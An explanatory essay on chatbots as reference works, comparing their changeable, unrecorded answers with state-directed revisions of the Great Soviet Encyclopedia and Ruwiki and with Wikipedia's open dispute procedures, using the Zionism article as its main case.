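# Language models as reference works: lessons from politically edited encyclopedias

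## What changes when people use a language model as a reference work

A reference work is a source that people consult for facts and usually accept without checking, such as an encyclopedia, dictionary, atlas or almanac. Someone who looks up the date of a treaty does so because they don't know it, so they are poorly placed to notice if the date is wrong. They could find the treaty itself, but that would usually take longer than is worthwhile, and people use reference works to avoid that effort.

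Readers decide whether to trust a reference work by who made it and how its makers handle mistakes, rather than by judging each entry. They look to the publisher's name and the scholars on the editorial board, and to correction slips and new editions or, on Wikipedia, edits that anyone can inspect. Both can mislead them. Governments in the Soviet Union and present-day Russia have pressed editors to rewrite encyclopedias, and a reader who saw only the new page had little chance of noticing.

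Chatbots now do part of this work. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini is a chat window on top of a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. The companies that make these chatbots did not set out to write an encyclopedia, and much of what people do with them, such as drafting emails or fixing code, is not looking things up.

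### How many people ask chatbots for facts

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, counted 1.2 billion weekly users in total in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. The figure was 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. More than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

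Not everyone who uses a language model wants facts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages into "asking" (the user wants information or clarification), "doing" (the user wants a finished product or a task done) and "expressing". Asking is the largest category outside work, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The data cover only accounts that individuals manage, and "clarification" includes much that nobody would look up in an encyclopedia.

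For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly, and used a model to sort the users' messages by topic. Seeking information was the most common topic, at 39.6% of requests. That average appears to give each chatbot equal weight, and it is raised by Perplexity, a conversational search product, at 63.3%. For ChatGPT the share was 34.2%. The model's labels matched the researchers' own on only 82% of a small test set, and people choose which chats to share, so the ChatGPT figure is no more precise than "about a third of requests".

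*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. Searching for information and doing tasks at work were the two most common uses. About four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information, including about half of those under 50 and a fifth of those aged 65 or older. Only 13% used them for news.

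That last gap matters because the most detailed surveys ask about news, so their figures leave out reference questions, such as when the Suez Canal opened. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) put weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier, with 1% calling AI their main source. The institute's annual survey reached almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford, where the institute is based. In the United States, Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026), written for Pew, reported that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, and 65% never did. Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reported that 8% had asked a chatbot about the 2026 elections.

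They also leave out people who read a model's answers without ever opening a chatbot. Google and Bing now show model-written summaries among their search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults in August 2026 said they saw these summaries at least sometimes, and 59% said they saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year before. Some of that rise may come from people noticing the summaries more. People who see the summaries may not read them, though six in ten adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they do.

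People also see the summaries when they are checking claims. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to find out whether a story is true. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found, using data from March 2025, that Google users who saw a summary were less likely to click through to another site than those who did not. Some of the people who use a search engine to check a claim will read only a model's paragraph about it.

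Whether people accept what they read is harder to establish. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20% of respondents trusted news from chatbots, but 44% of chatbot users did. Among Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57% told Pew that they run into inaccurate information at least sometimes, so many of them read with some suspicion. About half of the people who use chatbots for news, or a little less, say they always or often click through to the original story. They make up just 4% of the institute's respondents, against 19% who click through from search, mostly because only 9% of people in the markets surveyed use chatbots for news at all.

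Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked instead at what people type next, using a model to label users' replies to 489,283 chatbot answers. When users replied to a claim or recommendation that they could have checked, they asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. The rest of the time they carried on, though some may have checked elsewhere, which a chat record cannot show. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the famous example of people relying on an answer they should have checked, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers for filing case citations that an AI system had made up.

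The answers gave users little help in checking them. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers contained wording that appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a written web address. The first figure is probably too high, since their word-matching method was right only about two-thirds of the time in a small test. The second may be too low, since saved records can lose links that users saw on screen. Even after correcting the first figure, answers that appeal to authority outnumber those with addresses by about sixteen to one.

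### How a model produces an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training) and its context (all the text it is working from at that moment). Of the four steps behind an answer, two shape the weights and two shape the context.

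An official inquiry in 1945 estimated that about 1.5 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, and many later estimates are two or three million.

A developer first gathers an enormous quantity of text, including web pages, books and encyclopedia articles, and adjusts the model's weights until it predicts that text well. The trained model tends to complete a sentence about the famine's death toll with the figures that appeared in such sentences, favoring those that appeared more often, but it contains no entry on the famine. It picks up framing in the same way. If most of the text attributes the famine to the weather, or to the wartime government, the most likely answer will too. Where the training text has little on a subject, the model still produces fluent sentences, which is one way invented facts arise.

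Fine-tuning, the second step, is further training that shapes how the model behaves. People or other models score sample answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This strongly influences the model's tone, what it refuses, and how it handles disputed subjects. In the famine case, it affects whether the user gets one figure or a range with a note that historians disagree. According to Yan and colleagues, companies typically continue fine-tuning with conversation logs and human feedback.

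The system prompt comes third. It is a set of standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation, usually where the user can't see them. The operator may be the developer or another company that has built a product on the model. The instructions become part of the context and don't change the weights. An instruction to be brief might lead the model to give a single number instead of the range of estimates, and an instruction to prefer official sources might lead it to give 1.5 million.

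The fourth step, retrieval, happens only for some questions. Software runs a search, often of the web, and adds passages from the results to the context for the model to use in its answer. Retrieval lets a chatbot cover events later than its training data and attach links, but it also makes the answer depend on which documents the search finds. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, can draw on live posts from the social network X, while Perplexity consistently attaches citations to its answers. Retrieval is becoming more common. When ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported that use of its search had nearly tripled in a year. The model still composes the sentences. A link identifies a document the software fetched, and the reader has to open it to learn whether it supports the claim beside it.

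### How an answer differs from a printed page

A printed encyclopedia's entries exist before anyone opens the book, so a reviewer can read its entry on every famine of the twentieth century and judge them all. A chatbot writes its answer when someone asks, with no master copy for an editor to proofread or a critic to review, so a reviewer can only check a sample of its answers.

Two people who ask the same thing can also get different answers. The answer can vary with the random choice of tokens, the wording of the question, what the user said earlier in the conversation, the language they write in and, in products that keep notes on their users, what they said weeks ago. This flexibility is part of the appeal. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, the most common use in the Reuters Institute's survey, and a reader can't ask a printed page for a simpler explanation.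 But chatbot users lose the common text that readers of a printed work can check when they disagree over, say, a death toll. One user may be complaining about a sentence that the other has never seen.

A company can also change a chatbot's answers much faster than a publisher can change a printed encyclopedia, because the publisher has to print something and the old copies stay where they are. When Soviet editors wanted to remove an entry from volumes already on people's shelves, they had to send out replacement pages and ask subscribers to cut out the old ones. The operator of a chatbot can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, and every new conversation then starts from the new instructions. Replacing the model takes more work, but when the company makes the switch, answers on every subject can shift at once. The same speed lets a company fix a dangerous mistake in hours, whereas a misprint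 in a bound volume might mislead readers for decades.

Past chatbot answers are harder to check than past encyclopedia entries. A library can keep the 1911 and 1929 editions of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and anyone can compare their coverage of Ireland. Wikipedia keeps a public, dated list of every change to a page, including who made it and what the page contained before. Chatbots have no equivalent public record. Some companies let software developers use a dated version of a model for a while and later withdraw it. Others publish the weights, so anyone who downloaded an old version can keep running it, but the download doesn't include the system prompt or search results the chatbot used. For most past answers, the only evidence is what users happened to save.

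### Four questions for any reference work

These differences bear on four questions, which apply equally to a bound encyclopedia, a website and a chatbot.

1. Who can change its contents? For a printed work, the editors and publisher can, along with anyone in a position to give them orders. For a chatbot, it is whoever controls any of the four steps, and that includes outsiders who write the web pages that its search turns up.
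2. Can readers see that a change has happened? A silent revision is a change that nobody announces or records where readers can see it. Comparing editions exposes one in a printed work. An altered chatbot answer looks like any other answer.
3. What does a statement rest on? The term for this is provenance, the traceable link from a statement to its source. A footnote supplies it, if the footnote is honest. An answer that comes from the weights alone has none to offer, even when the wording mentions "research".
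4. Who puts an error right, and how? The person who spots the mistake needs somewhere to report it, someone with the power to act on the report, and a correction that reaches other readers and lasts.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, a chatbot can attach links to every sentence while its operator changes its instructions unannounced. The value of a good answer to the fourth question also depends on the answer to the second. Suppose one company quietly corrects a wrong death toll, and another quietly lowers a correct one because a government has complained. Users of both see only a new number, and without a public record of the change they cannot tell the correction from the falsification.

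## How states have rewritten encyclopedias

State-directed revision means changing what a reference work says because a government orders it or its law requires it. Every encyclopedia's editors have opinions that affect what they include, but state direction goes further than this ordinary bias because it stops editors from changing an entry when someone shows them better evidence.

The Soviet Union edited its main encyclopedia for political ends from the 1920s until its last years, and in 2023 a Russian project began doing something similar to a copy of Wikipedia. Outsiders know a good deal about both because they could compare the altered pages with earlier copies.

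### The Great Soviet Encyclopedia

The mathematician Otto Schmidt proposed the Great Soviet Encyclopedia in 1923, and the state publishing house brought out its first volume in 1926. According to *The beginnings of the Soviet encyclopedia* (Mazliak, 2016), its founders wanted to glorify "Marxist science" and the Soviet regime, and a great many of the country's best academics wrote for it. *Knowledge is Power* (Vladimirsky, 2019) describes an attempt to combine universal knowledge with the ideology of the day. This probably helped the state, because readers who had found the encyclopedia reliable on chemistry had some reason to believe it on politics.

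Stalin's purges reached the editorial board of the first Great Soviet Encyclopedia. The title page of the first volume listed Schmidt as chief of 14 editors, all of them Old Bolsheviks (party members from before the 1917 revolution), including Karl Radek and Nikolai Bukharin. Stalin had Radek imprisoned and Bukharin shot, and the other names also disappeared. By 1938, when volume 37 appeared, only Schmidt remained, according to TIME's report on the completion of the edition. Schmidt formed a new board that included Andrei Vyshinsky, the prosecutor at Bukharin's trial. The government had announced 30 volumes within six years, but subscribers got 65 over more than twenty years. They still had the volumes from the 1920s after many of the contributors had vanished.

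Even the signatures that readers relied on to know who wrote an article became unreliable. The first edition's article on dialectical materialism, the party's official philosophy, carried the name of Mark Mitin, a philosopher loyal to Stalin. According to the historian Roy Medvedev, the real author was Jan Sten, who wrote it before Stalin's police arrested him.

In a 1949 decree, the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, told the editors of the second edition to show "the superiority of socialist culture over the culture of the capitalist world". The edition ran to about 50 volumes, published between 1950 and 1958. The council also chose the editorial board, which answered only to the council. William Benton learned this by interviewing the editors at length. He published the rival *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and had sat in the US Senate, so he had reasons to portray them as propagandists,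 but the chief editor told him that they worked to the decree.

Scholars usually call the second edition the most doctrinaire and the third, 30 volumes that appeared between 1969 and 1978, the most neutral. Ribeiro de Matos (2025), in *Encyclopedia Through Its Own Lens*, disputes this after comparing two entries across all three editions. The entry on the "Encyclopedists", the French writers around Denis Diderot, had about 13,580 characters in the first edition, 3,530 in the second and 1,190 in the third. The earlier editors called these writers ideologists of the French bourgeoisie and explained their objections to the church and the crown at some length. Later editors said they wrote the French *Encyclopédie* and dropped most of the rest. Ribeiro de Matos concludes that the third edition reads as neutral partly because it contains less. Two entries out of about 100,000 can't settle that,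 but an editor can make a disputed subject sound calm by leaving out the dispute, and readers who judge bias by tone will find the result neutral.

### The Beria pages

Volume 5 of the second edition of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia went to press in September 1950. It included a full portrait of Lavrenty Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, and a long, admiring entry on him. Stalin died in March 1953. Beria's colleagues arrested him that summer, denounced him as an enemy of the people, and had him shot in December.

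Over the following winter, subscribers received a letter from the State Scientific Publishing House. The publisher "recommended" that they remove pages 21 to 24 from volume 5, along with the portrait between pages 22 and 23, and enclosed replacement pages. Subscribers were to cut out the old pages with scissors or a razor blade. TIME quoted these instructions at the time, and iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial*, a page for hobby bookbinders, translates the whole letter. The letter also advised subscribers to keep a margin of the old page to paste the new one onto. It did not mention Beria or give a reason for the change.

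The publisher had to fill the gap exactly, since page 25 was already on everyone's shelf, and the new material had to suit that point in the alphabet. The editors turned to Beria's neighbors. They expanded the entry on the Bering Sea about tenfold and gave it four photographs, and they also lengthened the entries on Friedrich Wilhelm von Bergholz, an eighteenth-century courtier, and on the philosopher George Berkeley. (Many later retellings have the Bering Strait instead, and some have the wrong volume.)

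So many people know about the change because the publisher's letter asked thousands of strangers to cut out the pages, which showed them where to look. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Book censorship is focus of library exhibit* reports that Barbara Jones, a rare-books curator at the university, said the notices went to librarians all over the world. Librarians at the university recalled that the package from Moscow included razor blades. They pasted in the new pages and left the old ones in place.

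The University of Illinois Library has since moved that volume to its closed stacks because it is rare. It keeps a later printing without the Beria article on the open shelves, and librarians have inserted photocopies of the article and of the request to remove it. Readers can therefore see what the entry contained, what replaced it, and who asked for the change. Wikipedia's page histories automatically provide much the same information.

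In TheArticle's *The importance of being Bering*, an engineer who worked in Budapest in 1953 recalls that the head of his department received the package, read the pages he was supposed to destroy, and worked out that Beria must have fallen. The memory can't be right in every detail, since Beria's disgrace had been public since July and the engineer remembers about 20 pages where the letter lists four. But it does illustrate the publisher's problem, which was that telling subscribers to destroy the article on Beria would make even those who had never looked him up want to read it.

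Nobody seems to have counted how many people did as the publisher asked. Copies with the original entry are now collectors' items, which suggests that many people complied, but later printings without Beria would also make the original scarce.

### Changes that needed no letter

Soviet editors made most of their revisions before publication, so subscribers did not have to alter their copies. None of the three editions of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia has an entry for Leon Trotsky, who led the Red Army in the civil war and later became Stalin's chief enemy, though they do have articles on "Trotskyism". The University of Illinois Library's guide refers readers looking for Trotsky to the Granat encyclopedia, which began before the revolution and includes him.

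Trotsky was one of many people the encyclopedia left out. According to the historian Jeff Loveland, quoted by Ribeiro de Matos, the proportion of biographies in the second edition was half that in the first, partly because the editors could no longer cover people the state had purged or blacklisted. After Stalin's death they restored thousands of missing biographies in a supplement. These omissions were a much larger change than the four Beria pages, but they are much less famous. A subscriber who had only the new volumes would have seen a complete alphabet with no pages cut out.

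The publisher of the *Small Soviet Encyclopedia*, a shorter companion work, changed Volume 9 partway through its print run. The volume went to press on March 28, 1941, with a planned run of 90,000 copies. Franklin Roosevelt is a "spokesman of the American bourgeoisie" in some copies and "an outstanding American statesman" in others. Binders had replaced the old leaves with new ones on browner paper. Abraham Brumberg, who edited a US government journal about communism, attributed the change to the German invasion of June 22, after which Moscow was fighting on the same side as Britain and wanted American goodwill. Brumberg inferred the motive, and he worked for the other side in the Cold War, but anyone can confirm the change by comparing the two versions. Readers with a single copy had no reason to suspect that other copies differed.

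Soviet leaders denounced Stalin's mass purges in 1956, but by November 1982 the editors of the newest official encyclopedia had cut every mention of them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin's purges omitted in new Soviet encyclopedia* (1982). Western historians at the time believed that the purges had involved up to a million executions and millions more deaths in labor camps.

In 1989, party ideologues were still pressing for particular wording, including a description of Lenin as the great leader and teacher of the world's workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When Facts Become Fiction*. Two years later the party was illegal and the editors were free to write what they liked, but they found this hard. Andrei Zaitsev, who headed the history department, said of the truth, "We don't know where it lies anymore," and added that historians didn't know either. The editors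 weren't sure how many people had suffered in the collectivization of agriculture, which of Stalin's associates to call organizers of mass repression, or what their own country would be called when the next volume came out. Zaitsev sometimes could not find any historian able to write an entry suitable for a reference work. The scholars he did find ranged politically from far left to far right, and their opinions tended to get into the text.

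The editors' trouble in 1991 shows that state-directed revision can do harm that outlasts the state. Censors can restore a deleted page in a day if they have kept it, but Soviet historians had spent decades writing to the party line, so the editors often had no reliable account to put back.

### Le Breton's cuts, and a who's who with holes in it

The *Encyclopédie*, which Diderot edited in Paris from 1751, included articles critical of the monarchy and the Catholic Church. Louis XV suspended it in 1752 for "destroying royal authority", according to Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025). In 1759 the crown withdrew its permission to publish. Diderot kept working in secret on the remaining ten volumes of text, which were to come out together.

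André Le Breton, the printer and one of the four publishers of the *Encyclopédie*, risked losing his business and his liberty. After Diderot had approved the final proofs, Le Breton and his foreman, Louis-Claude Brullé, cut or softened the passages they thought dangerous before printing. Diderot found out in 1764, when he looked up one of his own articles. He was furious but finished the job, and nobody told the subscribers. The extent of the cuts would probably still be unknown if a set of proofs showing the deleted passages had not survived. Scholars used it in the twentieth century to recover the text.

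Le Breton made these cuts without any official order, removing what he guessed officials would object to. A complete list of the French government's demands would therefore include none of his cuts.

*Das Deutsche Führerlexikon*, a who's who of Nazi Germany, appeared in May 1934 with the regime's approval. At the end of June, Hitler had a number of his own followers and some old opponents killed. In August the publisher issued a corrected version with blank spaces where the biographies of the purged had been. This was cruder than the Soviet revision twenty years later, which filled the gap with more about the Bering Sea. Anyone who opened the August version could see that someone was missing, and could find out who from a copy printed in May.

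### Ruwiki, a copy of Wikipedia edited to fit Russian law

The Great Russian Encyclopedia is the official successor to the Soviet encyclopedia. Vladimir Putin ordered it by decree in October 2002, and the state paid for all of it, according to the US-government-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2003). Its editor promised that it would reflect no ideology. It has since become source material for Ruwiki, according to Prospect, but most of Ruwiki's text came from elsewhere.

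Ruwiki is a fork, a separate copy of an openly licensed work that is edited under different rules. Wikipedia's license allows anyone to make one, and not all forks serve a state. Hamichlol, for example, is a censored encyclopedia for Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jewish readers. Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, which supports Wikipedia in Russia, launched Ruwiki in June 2023. His project copied Russian Wikipedia and began editing it to conform to Russian law.

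For a researcher, a fork has a great advantage over a printed encyclopedia, because the original is still online and the software records where the two parted. Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, used this to compare the two sites page by page:

1. They took the titles of all the articles in Russian Wikipedia in June 2023 and looked up the same titles on Ruwiki.
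2. Wikipedia's software gives each saved version of a page an ID number and stores the number of the version before it. Ruwiki runs on the same software, and the copied pages kept their numbers. The researchers took the latest version of each Ruwiki page and searched for its pair of numbers in the Russian Wikipedia history. If they found the pair, Ruwiki had copied the page and left it alone.
3. If they did not find it, someone at Ruwiki had edited the page. The researchers then went back through Ruwiki's own page history to the most recent version that did match.
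4. They compared that shared version with Ruwiki's latest one and listed the sentences that Ruwiki's editors had added, deleted or reworded, along with changes to references, images and categories.

Wikipedia's volunteers kept editing after the copy, so comparing the two sites as they stood in September 2023 would have counted every Wikipedia edit made since the copy as a change by Ruwiki. Comparing against the shared version avoids this error.

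The researchers processed 1,925,452 pages. Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 of them, or 1.75%. Another 17,745 (0.92%) were unavailable on Ruwiki, and the remaining 97.33% were plain copies. Editors had changed the wording on only about half of the changed pages. On the others, they had altered just references, tags, images or formatting.

The changed pages made up 1.75% of the total but drew 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, so the average changed page had about 8 times as many views as the average page. The pages where editors changed the wording made up 0.96% of the total and drew 9.6% of views, or 10 times the average per page. On Russian Wikipedia, the changed pages also had nearly twice the rate of reverts, which are edits that other editors undo because they consider them damaging. A high revert rate usually indicates a disputed subject.

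These are views of the Wikipedia pages, so they measure interest in the subjects, not how many people read Ruwiki's version. Some of the eightfold difference would probably appear with any group of editors, since people tend to edit pages they have heard of. One of the changes the researchers list is to the broadcast times of a television quiz show. Even so, because the changed pages are popular, a count of them greatly understates how often a reader would come across one.

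### What Ruwiki's editors changed

The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort the changes into types. The model summarized the edits to each of the 30,599 pages that had enough material. Software then grouped similar summaries, and the model named the groups and moved the pages that fitted badly.

| Type of change | Share of pages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 24.2% | A bay in the Dnipro delta moves from "Ukraine" to "Russia" |
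| Routine page data | 18.2% | New templates, fewer outdated references |
| Cultural and age labels | 11.8% | An 18+ tag on pages about adult films |
| War terminology | 11.2% | "Invasion" and "war" give way to vaguer terms |
| Removal of "edit with caution" notices | 10.4% | The page on a medal for "the return of Crimea" |
| Sanctions | 8.2% | The reason for the sanctions disappears |
| Russian law on medicines | 5.3% | A legal tag on the page for a sedative |
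| LGBT rights and history | 0.5% | Changes to entries on notable figures |
| Other | 10.2% | |

The three types that concern the war in Ukraine (territory, terminology and sanctions) make up about 44%, or roughly 13,400 pages, which is 0.7% of the encyclopedia. The rest is mostly routine maintenance or labels that Russian law requires.

The sorting should be treated with some caution, because the same model wrote the summaries, named the groups and rated whether pages fit them. At first it rated 78% of pages as belonging in their groups, and only 59% of those in the sanctions group. The 78% rose to 92% after the researchers moved the misfits, but that mainly shows that the model's outputs were consistent with each other. A measure that did not depend on these groups gives the broad finding better support. Ruwiki's editors had changed 77.5% of pages with links to both Ukraine and Russia.

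Some edits were very small. Wikipedia's page on Vladimir Samokish said that the EU, the US, Britain and other countries had sanctioned him because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ruwiki's editors kept the sanctions and the list of countries but removed the mention of the invasion. The shortened sentence is still true, so a fact-checker would pass it. In the entry on Zburevsky Kut, a bay in the Dnipro delta that few people would think of as a political topic, they changed one word, the name of the country.

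The editors also changed the sources. They most often added references to websites of the Russian government or of the administrations it had set up in occupied parts of Ukraine, and most often deleted references to Ukrainian government sites, including one with information on sanctions. A page can keep a full set of footnotes through such changes, so a reader has to check who published the sources.

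In August 2023, 53.24% of Ruwiki's edits were made between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC on weekdays, compared with 40.06% on Russian Wikipedia, and Ruwiki's editors did very little at weekends. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that many of them may have been paid staff, which would fit the founder's plan to rely on experts. Another explanation they mention is that Wikipedia's Russian-speaking volunteers live in more time zones. That would spread their edits around the clock, but it doesn't easily explain Ruwiki's quiet weekends. The window they chose only loosely matches a Moscow office day, since it runs from 11:00 to 20:00 Moscow time.

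The researchers started from Wikipedia's titles, so they missed any page that Ruwiki's editors had written from scratch. They also could not tell why the 17,745 unavailable pages were missing, though pages connected with the United States were unusually common among them. Their data end in September 2023, about three months after Ruwiki's launch, when the editing had barely started.

Ruwiki does better than the Soviet encyclopedia on one of the four questions, whether readers can see that a page has changed. Its pages have histories, which the researchers relied on. But a reader has to open the history and recognize which of its many versions came from Wikipedia, and almost nobody reads an encyclopedia that way. Ruwiki may also reach people who never visit it, since Medeyko announced in 2023 that the project's text would be used to train language models.

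### Blocking the original

A government can also stop its citizens from reading the original. China and Turkey have repeatedly blocked Wikipedia, as Trokhymovych and colleagues note. Turkey's longest block lasted from 2017 to 2020, ending after the country's constitutional court ruled against it. China extended its block to every language edition in 2019.

China also has a domestic substitute. Baidu, the country's main search company, launched the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike after the government had begun censoring Wikipedia, and its content follows the government's requirements. Unlike Ruwiki, it did not begin as a copy of Wikipedia, so the two have no shared starting version. A researcher can compare its entry on an event with Wikipedia's and see what is missing, but can't tell whether an editor removed something or nobody ever added it. Most people in China can't easily make that comparison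 because Wikipedia is blocked there.

According to Trokhymovych and colleagues, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts showed in 2021 that software trained on Wikipedia's text associated political concepts with noticeably different adjectives from software trained on a state-regulated online encyclopedia.

### Few changes, on the entries that matter most

In the clearest cases, the censors changed very little. The Soviet publisher replaced four pages and a portrait in a work of about fifty volumes, and Ruwiki's editors left 97% of the pages unchanged. The main exception is the biographies missing from the Soviet second edition, but its editors were writing a new work anyway. Leaving most of an encyclopedia alone takes less effort, and readers who check a few ordinary entries will find them accurate.

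So it matters a great deal which entries a checker picks. Someone who opens two Ruwiki pages at random has about a 3.5% chance of finding at least one that its editors changed, compared with 95% for two pages linked to both Ukraine and Russia. The entries most worth checking are those that people in power would care about, and a checker can usually guess which those are from the last few years of news.

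In nearly every case, people found the change, or worked out its extent, by comparing the altered copy with another one. Librarians in Illinois had the Beria pages, Diderot's proofs survived, and Russian Wikipedia was still online when Ruwiki's editors were altering their copy. The historical record is therefore probably skewed toward revisions for which a second copy survived, and nobody knows how many others there were.

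## How Wikipedia settles disputes over contested entries

Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, so a reader who suspects that an editor has slanted one can check what changed. The article's revision history lists each change, usually with a short note on the reason for it, and readers can compare any two versions side by side. Each article also has a talk page, where editors argue about it, and Wikipedia keeps that page's history too.

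Volunteers write Wikipedia's articles, and they also write most of its rules and enforce them. There is no chief editor, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, generally stays out of decisions about content. Volunteers who disagree about a sentence rely on three content rules and a series of escalating procedures. Since 2024, editors have gone through most of those procedures in a dispute over one sentence in English Wikipedia's article on Zionism.

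### The three content rules

- Neutral point of view: editors must present the significant views that reliable sources have published, fairly and in proportion, without taking a side.
- Verifiability: a reader must be able to check that a statement comes from a reliable source. An editor who can't supply one loses the argument, even if the statement is true.
- No original research: editors may not add facts or interpretations of their own. Someone outside Wikipedia has to have published them first.

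Together these rules make editors argue about sources rather than about what is true. This helps because people who will never agree about the events of 1948 can still agree on what a book contains. Suppose an editor has read diplomatic letters from the 1930s and concludes that a claim about Zionist aims is false. The editor can't rely on the letters alone, because interpreting them is original research. They have to cite a historian who has studied the letters and published that conclusion, and then show that enough other historians agree for the view to deserve space.

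Wikipedia editors can disagree about which books count as reliable sources and how many historians must hold a view for it to be "significant". They also argue over whether to state a claim as fact or attribute it to the people who hold it.

### One sentence about Zionism

Until the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Wikipedia's article on Zionism opened by describing a movement for "a homeland for the Jewish people in Palestine". In August 2024 an editor added a sentence to the opening saying that Zionists wanted a Jewish state with the largest territory and Jewish population they could get, and "as few Palestinian Arabs as possible". The sentence has 17 citations, to historians including Benny Morris, Rashid Khalidi and Ilan Pappé. *How Wikipedia Rewrote Zionism* (Zlochin, 2026) argues that the article misrepresents Morris and others.

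An editor who objects to a new sentence can revert it in a click or two. The author is then supposed to make the case for it on the talk page instead of putting it back. Administrators (experienced editors with extra powers) block people who keep reverting each other. On pages about the Arab–Israeli conflict, each editor is limited to one revert a day.

*Palestine-Israel articles 5* (Bri, 2024), a report for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper *The Signpost*, summarized an analysis of 12 threads on the Zionism article's talk page between June and October 2024. The arguments ran for months, the same people kept taking part, and there were many sockpuppets, extra accounts that one person uses to pose as several people.

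When editors can't agree on a talk page, one of them can open a request for comment, which invites people from elsewhere on the site to join the discussion. An uninvolved editor then closes the discussion and decides the outcome based on how many people support each side and how well their arguments fit the rules. According to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Place Moratorium on Controversial Sentence in Zionism Article* (2025), the request on the Zionism sentence closed on January 4, 2025, and the closing editor found the sentence neutral enough to stay.

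When editors disagree over a title, a volunteer called the closer weighs the arguments as well as the level of support. In July 2024, after two months of debate, editors renamed an article on allegations against Israel "Gaza genocide". According to the closer's statement, quoted in Jewish Journal, this title clearly had the most support, and its defenders' arguments were better grounded in reliable sources. Neither side had won the argument about which title the neutrality rules favored. The closer called the result "a rough consensus".

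Later in January 2025 the Arbitration Committee ruled on the wider editing dispute over Israel and Palestine. The committee is the final stage of Wikipedia's dispute process. Editors elect its 15 members from among themselves, and it can bar people from a subject or from the whole site. It rules on editors' behavior, not on content. It barred eight editors from the topic, six pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israel, according to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*. The misconduct in the case included overriding each other's revisions, closing debates unilaterally, trading insults and misrepresenting sources. One of the eight had written the Zionism sentence, which stayed in the article.

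On January 27 an editor called Bob drobbs proposed softer wordings for the sentence. Opponents replied that three weeks was too soon to reopen the question. Others pointed out that two editors who had dominated the January discussion were now banned from the topic. The sentence's defenders answered that they would have had enough support without those two, and that throwing out a consensus because a banned editor took part is "gravedancing", which Wikipedians consider bad form.

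Two days later another editor proposed a moratorium, and on February 21 an administrator imposed one for 12 months, counting 19 editors for a moratorium of some length and four against. Discussion of changing the sentence was to "end immediately". The administrator suggested that editors could reopen it early if two new reliable sources brought new information. Moratoria are rare, and Wikipedia's guidance, quoted by JNS, a Jewish news agency, is to use them "with caution", since any editor can normally start a discussion at any time. Tamzin Hadasa Kelly, an administrator, compared this one to a parliament forbidding itself to do something, since it can always lift the ban. The moratorium lapsed in February 2026, and the sentence was still there in late October.

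Critics describe this as a small group locking in a falsehood. Asaf Romirowsky, a Middle East historian who heads a pro-Israel scholars' organization, told Jewish Journal that the sentence is false because the diplomatic correspondence shows Zionists looking for ways to coexist. Under the content rules, that objection has to be restated as a claim about what historians have concluded from the correspondence, and editors had already considered and rejected a version of that argument. The moratorium is harder to defend because, although it saved people from repeating an argument they had just finished, it also barred discussion in the year when the bans had changed who would take part.

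Zlochin used the revision history to measure how much the whole article had changed. In October 2023 it was more than twenty years old, with over 27,000 words and nearly 3,000 contributors. By mid-2026 about 20% of that text remained. Material on colonialism had become about two and a half times as common, and material on antisemitism and persecution had fallen by about half. Zlochin argues that new scholarship can't explain this, since the books the article relies on most are decades old.

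That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the editors were catching up with new research, but it doesn't show that the 2023 version matched the old research better. Finding that out would mean comparing both versions with the historians' work. Some of the turnover is probably trimming, because 27,000 words is far longer than Wikipedia's editors like an article to be. Still, Zlochin could do the calculation from home, which nobody could have done for the second edition of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia while it was being written.

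### Locks and noticeboards

Administrators can lock a page, usually for only some editors. To edit pages about the Arab–Israeli conflict, an account must be at least 30 days old and have made 500 edits. This makes sockpuppet accounts harder to set up, but it also keeps out a historian who has just signed up to fix a mistake.

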